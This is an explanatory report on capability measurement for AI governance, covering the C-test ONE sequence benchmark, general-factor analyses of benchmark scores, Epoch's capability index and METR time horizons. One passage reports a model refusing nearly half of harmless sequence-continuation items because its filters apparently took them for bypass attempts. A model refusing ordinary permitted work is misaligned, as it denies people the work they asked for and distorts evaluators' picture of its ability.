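The best language model, GPT-4.5, reproduced all 100 binary sequences, but it listed positions each time, so it scored 0.419 × 1/10, or about 0.042. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues give a perfect 1.000 to their own method, which estimates complexity by running a huge number of tiny programs. They say that it excels "by design". The score also uses this method to measure compression, so the comparison can't show independently that the method is more intelligent. The penalty for printing is also hard to justify when a sequence has no pattern, since no other description would be much shorter. The models tested are old, with GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 among the newest, so the results are weak evidence about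 models now on the market.

The deeper disagreement is over whether a test should let models benefit from what they already know. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also tried integer sequences, on which the language models did much better. They attribute this to memorised formulas and recommend using only binary sequences. Hernández-Orallo considers shared knowledge a legitimate part of intelligence, and lets a model benefit from knowing the months or the chemical elements. He also criticises SuperARC for using a fixed list of sequences and for allowing more than one plausible continuation. The second criticism applies to its prediction tests, but matters less when the task is to reproduce a sequence the model has been shown.

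Someone concerned with dangerous capabilities has reason to agree with Hernández-Orallo here, because a model that has memorized how to exploit a software flaw can cause the same damage as one that works it out.

### How solid is the scale?

The upper end of C-test ONE depends on only ten items above 190 bits, and Qwen3-14B is the only reference machine that certified any of them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten on most attempts. With so few items, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 3% to 56%, so its true rate might be well above the one third that defines the start of the range. Two of the ten are also easier than their position suggests, since the six strongest models got them right on 61% and 78% of attempts. Qwen3-14B needed a description of these items that spelled out lists such as the chess pieces and the colours of the rainbow, which added many bits. Hernández-Orallo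 accepts that the position and length of the range are uncertain.

The difficulty values in bits are also upper limits, because nobody can try every possible description. One item uses month names spelled backwards, and its difficulty of 50.3 bits comes from the hint "Month names reversed". The hint "Months reversed" takes slightly fewer bits and would quite possibly have worked, but Hernández-Orallo's program never tested it.

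It is unclear how much the theory improves the predictions. Levin complexity has a correlation with success of −0.79, but the number of characters in the original rule does nearly as well, at −0.68. The running-time term, which distinguishes Levin's measure from Kolmogorov's, improves the correlation by only 0.01. Among items above 101 bits, Levin complexity has a clearer lead in predicting the results of the six strongest models, at −0.48 against −0.31 for the length of the rule. But −0.48 is still much weaker than −0.79, and it applies to the models that a regulator would care about most.

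The choice of reference machine affects rankings less than the theory allows. Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two other small models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning. The backwards months task went from 50 bits to 114 and 128, because neither model could do it with a short hint. Yet the rankings of the twelve examinees were almost identical across the three machines, with correlations from 0.92 to 0.99. Hibbard, as well as Leike and Hutter, proved that a perverse machine can produce almost any ranking, but language models trained on human text are apparently not perverse in that way. However, the sample is small, with only three machines, two of them from the same family.

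The numbers depend on which model serves as the machine. Abilities under Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, so a limit of 150 bits under Qwen3-14B would be about 219 bits under Qwen3-8B. Any rule would therefore have to name the exact model. The scale could then stay fixed for years, because a saved copy of an open-weight model doesn't change. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis has no such fixed reference.

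Refusals are a more immediate problem. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of 213 attempts on the unquestionable items, perhaps because its safety filters classified the strange sequences as bypass attempts. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version that passes refused requests to another Anthropic model. That model supplied roughly two fifths of the answers, so the final score of about 140 bits reflects both models. The score is no higher than that of Gemini 3.6 Flash, the cheap model that wrote the questions.

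Leaving out the refused items would not reveal Fable's real ability either, because they tend to be harder. Among the certified items, those that Anthropic's models refused at least once had a median difficulty of 176 bits, compared with 45 for the others. Treating the remaining non-answers as missing leaves the overall correlation at −0.79, so refusals do little to weaken the claim that bits measure difficulty. They distort an individual model's score much more, and dangerously, because they can make the model look weaker than it is.

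### What 160 bits would tell a decision-maker

Taken literally, an ability of 160 bits means that a model has an even chance of continuing a sequence whose rule takes Qwen3-14B about 160 bits to describe and follow. The setting is narrow because the model receives one prompt, has no tools, and can write at most 16,000 tokens. It cannot try something and see what happens. Legg and Veness objected that the original C-test leaves out exploration because it has no interaction, and the objection applies equally to the new version. Someone breaking into a network spends much of the time exploring. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step.

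The hardest items also show that the upper end of the scale measures skill at finding hidden rules. One, at 303 bits, names snooker balls in order and attaches a number to each. For the fourth ball, brown, the rule multiplies 4 by the ball's value of 4, squares the result to get 256, adds the digits to get 13, adds 4, and reverses 17 to get 71. The last step halves even numbers, so 71 stays the same. None of the twelve models solved the item in any of their 36 attempts. A future model that did would be extraordinarily good at finding hidden rules, which could conceivably help it decode an unfamiliar file format or find a flaw in a cipher. But nobody has shown that it would help, and the item tests no knowledge of security or biology. The most common subjects in the pool of themes are cuisine, sport, law, farming and games.

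A gain of 20 bits corresponds to about a million times more work for a blind search, but language models don't search blindly, and the relationship between bits and real tasks is unknown. The gain therefore doesn't make a model a million times more capable of harm, or even of solving sequences. Hernández-Orallo compares the abilities with ECI, not with any test of hacking or virology. Before a limit of, say, 200 bits could serve as a deployment threshold, someone would have to run the same models through dangerous-capability evaluations and see how many pass above and below it.

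Even within the test, a model's average can be a poor guide to its result on a particular item. One sequence at 201 bits uses the chemical elements and keeps doubling two numbers in turn. GPT-5.6 Sol, with an ability of about 160 bits, found the doubling but not the second number, and failed all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 5, at about 132 bits, succeeded every time. A rule restricting models above 150 bits would have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol but not to Claude Sonnet 5, even if solving this item had been the only way into a bank's network.

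C-test ONE could be more useful as a screen for comparing successive versions of one model, provided that refusals are rare and both versions have the same token budget. A rise from 160 to 220 bits would be hard to dismiss as noise if a larger set of hard items confirmed it. A developer can also generate new items at that level, so the test would not become too easy as the model improved.

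## The general factor in benchmark scores

C-test ONE and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rank language models in roughly the same order. More generally, a model that outscores others on graduate-level science questions usually outscores them on programming and most other tests. When scores on all the tests in a battery correlate positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Charles Spearman noticed it in people's test scores in 1904 and proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or g, caused it.

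A general score can be used to warn of a dangerous ability only if that ability rises with the rest. This is more likely if benchmark scores move together because of one underlying ability than if they do so for some incidental reason. Researchers have mostly used factor analysis, a statistical method that grew out of Spearman's work, to find out which explanation is right.

### From correlations to a factor

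Factor analysis treats each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. The scores go into a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The analyst rescales every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then computes the correlation between each pair of columns. The simplest version of the method assumes that

xⱼ = λⱼ · g + eⱼ,

where xⱼ is a model's rescaled score on benchmark j and g is its position on the general factor. The loading λⱼ is the strength of the link between the benchmark and the factor. The remainder eⱼ covers everything peculiar to that benchmark, such as a skill that no other benchmark requires, badly worded instructions or luck. If the assumption holds, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 will correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

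A quick way to judge the strength of the factor is to find the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most between models, using weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. Suppose that three benchmarks all correlate at 0.8:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
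| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation, so the best weights are equal, and the first eigenvalue is the sum of any row of the correlation matrix, which is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Each rescaled benchmark has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3 and the first component accounts for 2.6/3, or 87%, of it. The other two eigenvalues are 0.2 each. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, all three eigenvalues would be 1 and the first component would account for only 33%.

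If k benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first principal component explains (1 + (k − 1) · r) / k of the variance in scores. With r at 0.8, that share is 87% for three benchmarks and 82% for twelve, so the general factor looks stronger when fewer benchmarks are used.

Principal component analysis describes all the variance in benchmark scores, including variance specific to single benchmarks. Factor analysis proper describes only the common variance, the part that benchmarks share. The percentage reported for a general factor can therefore refer to either total. If the analyst extracts only one factor, it accounts for 100% of the common variance by definition, so any lower percentage of the common variance depends on how many factors the analyst chose to extract.

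The choice of benchmarks also shapes the factor. Suppose a battery has two coding tests and two biology tests, and that tests of the same kind correlate at 0.9 and tests of different kinds at 0.5. Every test then correlates with the first component at 0.85. If four more coding tests with the same correlations are added, the coding tests' correlation with the component rises to 0.94 and the biology tests' correlation falls to 0.66. The component now accounts for about 43% of the variation in biology scores, down from 72.5%, but its share of the variation across all tests rises from 72.5% to 77.5%. The "general" factor therefore looks stronger even though it has become largely a coding factor and the models haven't changed.

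A battery built around another theme can also produce a strong factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a creativity factor that accounts for 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores across six creative domains. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy on letter-string analogies, a measure of fluid reasoning. But one narrow reasoning test can't capture everything that general benchmarks measure, so much of the creativity factor may still reflect general capability.

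### How strong the factor is

Burnell and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt with language models, using 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they called language modeling, reasoning and comprehension. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that the factors were correlated and that the factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as one might expect with so few language models.

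Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They expected the models' abilities to divide into the same categories as human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get that structure to fit. Every test loaded heavily on one factor, and the average correlation between tests was 0.73.

Later work has mostly confirmed a dominant factor. Kearns used 4,395 open models and 19 kinds of puzzle from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used ten benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 snapshot of the same leaderboard. It listed 548 configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting), but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Krakauer (2026),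 in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, had complete results for 19 models on five well-known benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of common variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of common variance |
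| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of total variance |

Epoch AI, which publishes ECI, found in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that the general factor explained only about half of the total variance in scores. Its set of benchmarks was more varied and included video, computer use and a factory-building game. Many models also lacked scores on many benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models.

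According to Krakauer, a first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's test scores. Language models therefore look more one-dimensional than people, at least on the benchmarks researchers have chosen for them.

### One factor or eight?

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and identified eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. They kept factors with an eigenvalue above 1 (the Kaiser rule) and required the factors together to explain 85% of the variance.

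Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above its cutoff of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its cutoff of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor. Kearns applied the same method and kept five, probably partly because the sample was much larger. Random data for a few dozen models can produce sizeable eigenvalues by chance, but with thousands of models those eigenvalues all stay close to 1, so a fairly small factor can exceed the cutoff.

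Maimon and colleagues also assumed that their factors were uncorrelated. If some general ability helps with every task, that assumption spreads it over several factors and makes them look more independent than they are. Zhu allowed the factors to correlate for this reason. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number of factors, and their profiles are still informative. The profiles showed quite different strengths in two models with almost identical ratings on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences.

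A compromise is to assume that each benchmark measures both a general factor and something specific to that benchmark. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 open models and six benchmarks, and preferred this one. Under this structure, models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the part specific to an instruction-following benchmark and worse on the part specific to a test of "soft reasoning", while the general factor changed far less. A developer watching only the general factor could miss both changes.

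The distinction matters most at the top of the ranking, where a release rule would apply. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for noise, and got an order broadly similar to the leaderboard's (rank correlation 0.86). But only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% remained in the top 1% of the new ranking.

### Model size and release date

One explanation for the factor is that larger models do better at everything. In Kearns's data, model size, measured by number of parameters, accounts for 47% of the variation in the main factor. Hardy and colleagues also found that the general factor rises steadily with size, while most of the benchmark-specific parts hardly rise.

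Kearns concludes that the general factor is "illusory", a stand-in for model size that earlier researchers mistook for an ability. His preferred statistical model includes size and corrects for the flattening of scores near the bottom and top of a benchmark. In it, three factors replace the dominant one, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. But when Kearns kept the correction and left out size, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The correction alone was enough to break up the dominant factor, so the comparison doesn't show that size had created it.

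A link with model size also wouldn't clearly make the general factor any less of an ability, since larger models may score higher because their size makes them more capable. A model that can write a working cyberattack is equally dangerous whether or not its size explains that ability.

Developers of the leading models seldom publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release dates. The date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then removed the date trend from each benchmark and repeated the analysis, which lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 percentage points before seeing the data, and reports the actual drop of 14.9 as a failed prediction. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Krakauer made a similar adjustment, and the first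 component fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks remained positive.

Time therefore explains some of the pattern but probably not all of it. Release date, like size, is only a proxy for other things, such as the better data and training methods used for newer models. Removing the time trend therefore removes real progress along with any coincidental correlation.

Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmark scores that cover a long period will correlate strongly even if current models have different strengths. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually wants to compare it with its immediate predecessor or with rivals released around the same time. A correlation calculated over several years overstates how informative the general score is for that comparison.

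### Is the factor getting weaker?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked and then began to fragment. Across four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the following six months, and 64% among later ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in the last period. They may have gained more on hard mathematics than on other tasks.

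The three periods contained eight, seven and four models. If four models had purely random scores on four tests, the first component would typically explain around 60% of the variance, because so few points can't spread out in many directions. The 64% figure is therefore almost no evidence about whether the factor has weakened. Comparing only models of similar age also tends to lower correlations, since the models differ less. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time and kept all the earlier ones, the first component stayed above 90%. In Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026, the first component still explained 79.4% of the total variance across twelve benchmarks.

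Krakauer offers a second argument for specialization. After he removed the first component from the five-benchmark data, the ten correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. But the benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, so each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, and a model ahead on one benchmark must be behind on another. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive, such as 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and 0.53 between school arithmetic and coding, are better evidence. They suggest that some groups of tests share more than the general factor.

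### One ability, or many that rise together

A strong factor doesn't establish that a single ability exists. Krakauer separates g as a statistical regularity from g as a cause, and psychologists have argued for a century about whether it is a cause. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson suggested that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes. Any two tests would share some of these processes, so their scores would correlate even if no single process was involved in every test.

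Training data could have a similar effect in language models. Developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text, and a model trained on more of this text will have been trained on more chemistry, law and computer code. Its scores in these subjects would rise together without any improvement in a reasoning ability common to all three.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own data and effort, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

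A smaller second component in Epoch AI's data is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and apparently this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI notes that the component is only borderline significant. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialized training data stronger evidence, though training on such data might still generalize well.

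In the deep world, a developer could hardly make a model much better at science without also making it better at hacking, and the general score would reflect both improvements. In the contingent world, a developer could train a model specifically to attack networks while barely changing its average score, or leave out the relevant data and get a high-scoring model with little skill at hacking.

Epoch AI suggests testing this by checking whether an unusual benchmark that models have not trained on still correlates with general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar for a different purpose. They adapted three psychological tests, covering abstract patterns, spatial working memory and noticing when a rule has changed. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of eleven standard benchmarks, as we would expect if the deep view is right. But the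 picture version of the pattern test had almost no correlation with that average (0.09). The models' weak vision may partly explain this, and ten models are too few to settle the question.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that an evaluator can measure how broadly a model performs by averaging over a stated range of tasks, without assuming that an underlying "intelligence" exists. This is a good defence of using an average to summarise the tasks it includes, but a weaker defence of using it to predict performance on other tasks. To infer a model's skill at virology from its scores in mathematics and coding, an evaluator has to assume that something links these skills and will continue to do so.

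### Why models are unlike human test-takers

Krakauer cites research finding that g, the general factor in human test scores, predicts job performance, education and health, and that factors from independently designed test batteries correlate above 0.95. The general factor in language models' benchmark scores has the same mathematical form but comes from a very different population.

Developers build each new model to beat earlier ones, often on the same benchmarks used in the analysis, whereas nobody designs the people who take intelligence tests to outscore last year's group. Hardy and colleagues also point out that many leaderboard entries are modified or merged copies of a few base models. The 4,395 models in Kearns's sample therefore provide much less information than 4,395 unrelated people would, and the most popular model families have an outsized influence on the result.

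People and models also find different things difficult. Haznitrama and colleagues compared which versions of their tasks were hard for each. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's pattern of difficulty about as well as people match one another. For the other eight models, the match was close to zero or negative. On the working-memory test, people did nearly perfectly once they could see a record of their earlier moves, but several models with the full record scored near zero on the hardest picture version. We can usually assume that an adult who solves hard problems can also solve easy ones, but that assumption is riskier for a language model.

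Finally, factor analysis describes only how the tested models differ, so a factor's share of the variance gives no information about how capable any of them is. If every model in a sample could give equally good help with a biological weapon, that ability would have no variance and would not affect the factor.

### One factor, but better predictions from several

These problems all bear on what psychologists call construct validity. Kearns explains two traditional requirements for it: tests of the same ability should correlate with one another, and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities. If a mathematics benchmark correlates as closely with geography trivia as with other mathematics benchmarks, there is little reason to say it measures mathematics. Language model benchmarks meet the second requirement only weakly. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks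 in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Zhu asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools, measure anything distinct. In the structural test, which adjusted for release date, they did not form a factor of their own, because parallel analysis again kept only one factor. They grouped together when Zhu extracted three factors anyway, but Zhu treats that result as exploratory.

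Zhu got a different result from the predictive test, which withheld one benchmark at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. For the economic benchmarks, the average accounted for 77% of the variation and the three factors for 81%. Squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), a small gain but unlikely to be due to chance. The three factors also did better on seven of the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information is not specific to economic tasks.

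This result holds for linear prediction methods. Methods based on decision trees favoured the average, although they were less accurate overall on the economic benchmarks. Zhu also included the other economic benchmarks among the predictors, so the test can't show how well academic scores alone would have predicted performance.

The two findings are compatible because the tests use different criteria. With 96 configurations, a second factor needs an eigenvalue of 1.57 to count. A real but modest factor will fall below that threshold but can still improve predictions. "Only one factor" therefore means that no second factor was large enough to pass, not that one number contains everything worth knowing.

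Even the 77% leaves substantial prediction error, typically 0.47 of a standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model predicted to score in the middle of the field has about a one in three chance of ending up below the 32nd percentile or above the 68th. These figures are for ordinary benchmarks that resemble the ones in the average, and a hazardous ability may be less closely related to those benchmarks.

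Zhu recommends that leaderboards report benchmarks separately and that buyers compare models released at about the same time. A developer deciding whether to release a model has even more reason to look at the separate scores, because it already has them and averaging them loses some of the information.

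## Capability indices that put all models on one scale

Comparing models benchmark by benchmark works well when they were released at about the same time. It becomes difficult over longer periods because benchmarks saturate, meaning that the leading models all score too close to the maximum for the scores to distinguish them. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. FrontierMath Tier 4 was one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks in late 2025, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released less than a year later, reports a score of 98% on it. A benchmark can also be too hard to distinguish between models. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would have scored zero on FrontierMath.

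A capability index puts models on one scale by linking tests of different difficulty. Suppose an old model and a middling one both took an easy test, and the middling model and a new one both took a hard test. The middling model's two results indicate how much harder the second test is, so we can compare the old and new models although they never took the same test. With funding from Google DeepMind, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a statistical method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

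### Fitting the scale

The method is a relative of item response theory (IRT), which psychologists use to place the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. IRT normally works with right and wrong answers to individual questions. Few developers publish those for language models, so Ho and colleagues use each model's overall score on a benchmark:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

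C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The sigmoid σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b is large when the benchmark's questions are similar in difficulty, because a small increase in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

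Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so a computer program estimates them from the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The fit takes a few seconds.

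Unlike Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI doesn't set the weights in its index by hand, but it still chooses the benchmarks. If it split one benchmark into two similar halves and entered them separately, that benchmark would count roughly twice as much, even though the questions and answers were the same.

The scores also don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference between capability and difficulty matters. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

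With these values, anyone can work out a WinoGrande score by hand. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so its predicted score is

σ(1 · (1.60 − 0)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)) = 1 / 1.202 ≈ 83%.

GPT-5, with a capability score of 2.65, should get 93% on WinoGrande, so the benchmark barely separates it from GPT-4, which was released more than two years earlier. A benchmark with a difficulty of 2.6 and a slope of 4 would separate them much better, because GPT-4 would score σ(−4), or about 2%, and GPT-5 σ(0.2), or about 55%.

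Such predictions are typically off by about ten percentage points. Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the line predicted the scores about equally well.

### Where the leading models stand

Epoch AI scales its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no upper limit. By June 2026, the index combined 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them to get a score.

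In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. In the October 23 edition, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Gemini 4 Argon level with Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | ECI | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | November 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | October 2026 |
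| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | October 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | fixed by definition |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | fixed by definition |

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) lists it and Claude Fable 5.2 as the top two models on the index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also ranks these two highest, with Fable 5.2 first. Hong gave these two and four other models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

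The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The rate was 6 points a year among models without reasoning. The original paper uses the WinoGrande scale and puts progress among the leading models at 0.55 units a year.

### From index points to hours of work

A score of 2.65 units or 150 points is hard to translate into what a model can do. Ho and colleagues therefore relate the scale to the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

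Ho and colleagues took the models for which they had both measures. They used about 60% of them to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and checked the line on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same exercise, the median was 62%. The fitted line is

time horizon = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58) minutes.

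For GPT-5, the formula gives a time horizon of e^(3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58) = e^5.20, which is about 181 minutes, or three hours. The formula appears in the paper without a unit, but only minutes reproduce the paper's forecast of a 17-week time horizon in October 2028, at a capability of about 4.5. Those are 168-hour weeks, so the same task would take a person working 40 hours a week about 70 weeks.

Time horizon depends exponentially on capability, so small errors in the capability score lead to large errors in the estimated time horizon. The ten best models in the paper were within about 0.2 units of each other, and a difference of that size doubles the time horizon. The fit is strong partly because capability scores and time horizons both rise from year to year, which also strengthens correlations between benchmarks.

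In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

ECI implies a time horizon longer than 27 hours for Claude Fable 5.2. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, or nearly five doublings, which would raise GPT-5's three hours to about 84. The comparison is rough, since METR has changed its tasks and the 27 hours may belong to a different model. But a threefold gap is large enough to cast doubt on using the old conversion for current models, and Epoch AI describes that conversion only as it stood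 at launch.

### Why time horizons are getting harder to measure

Kinniment and colleagues also warn, in the full title of their update, that the capabilities they track "are getting harder to measure". Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so there were fewer and fewer tasks the best models could fail. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes the effect on its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. It had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, the interval covers about 0.7 capability units, or more than a year of progress.

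Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists attempt each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

Many important tasks also have no answer that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure therefore applies only to tasks with checkable answers. An attacker can see at once whether a break-in has succeeded, so the figure is probably a better guide to hacking than to a long biology project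 in which nobody knows for weeks whether a step has failed.

### Scores at the extremes

The S-curve is nearly flat at both ends, so scores there contain little information. Suppose the best model gets 2% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is about 1 unit above the model's capability if the slope is 4, and about 2 units above if the slope is 2. At 0.55 units a year, models would reach 50% in less than two years in the first case and in three and a half years in the second, and a single low score isn't enough to tell which slope is right. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason. When a model finally does well on such a benchmark, the program revises the difficulty, which can also change the capability estimates of other models.

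Perfect scores cause a similar problem. The S-curve never reaches 100%, so fitting a perfect score exactly would require infinite capability. The usual solution is to lower the score slightly before fitting. With a slope of 4, a score of 99% puts a model 1.15 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 1.73 units above. The difference equals about a year of progress, although the model's other results would reduce the effect on its estimated capability. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, finds that the size of this adjustment affects the current index. It matters most for the strongest models, which have the most near-perfect scores and are the most likely to be dangerous.

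Scores also depend on the test setup. ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to the developer's models, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, always in the same way, but takes most results from other sources, which may use different prompts, tools and amounts of computing power.

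When a model had several results on the same benchmark, Ho and colleagues used the highest. This is sensible for safety purposes, but it favours models that many people have tested. A model whose only result comes from a poor setup will look weaker than it is.

### Equal scores, different strengths

The equation gives each model a single capability score, so it predicts that a model will be equally strong in every subject. The residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores, show where this is wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on images. The pattern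 is consistent with the "Claudiness" component that Epoch AI found in much the same data.

Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some subjects. A Math-ECI of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 170. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in general, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in general and 167 in software engineering. A rule that used the general score to restrict the model better at software engineering would have restricted GPT-6 Astra instead of Claude Fable 5.1.

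The problem is worse for test-takers who differ more. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which extends the method and adds people to the scale, notes that most people do almost perfectly on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while many models do the opposite. No single number can reproduce both rankings, so the extension uses four numbers.

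Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. The original 38 benchmarks were poorly suited to detecting a specialist in hacking or virology. Cybench was the only one devoted to hacking, and most models scored near the bottom of it, where differences in capability barely change the score. None tested practical work with viruses. Epoch AI has since added a Cyber ECI, which draws on many hacking benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

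### Would a cut-off keep its meaning for two years?

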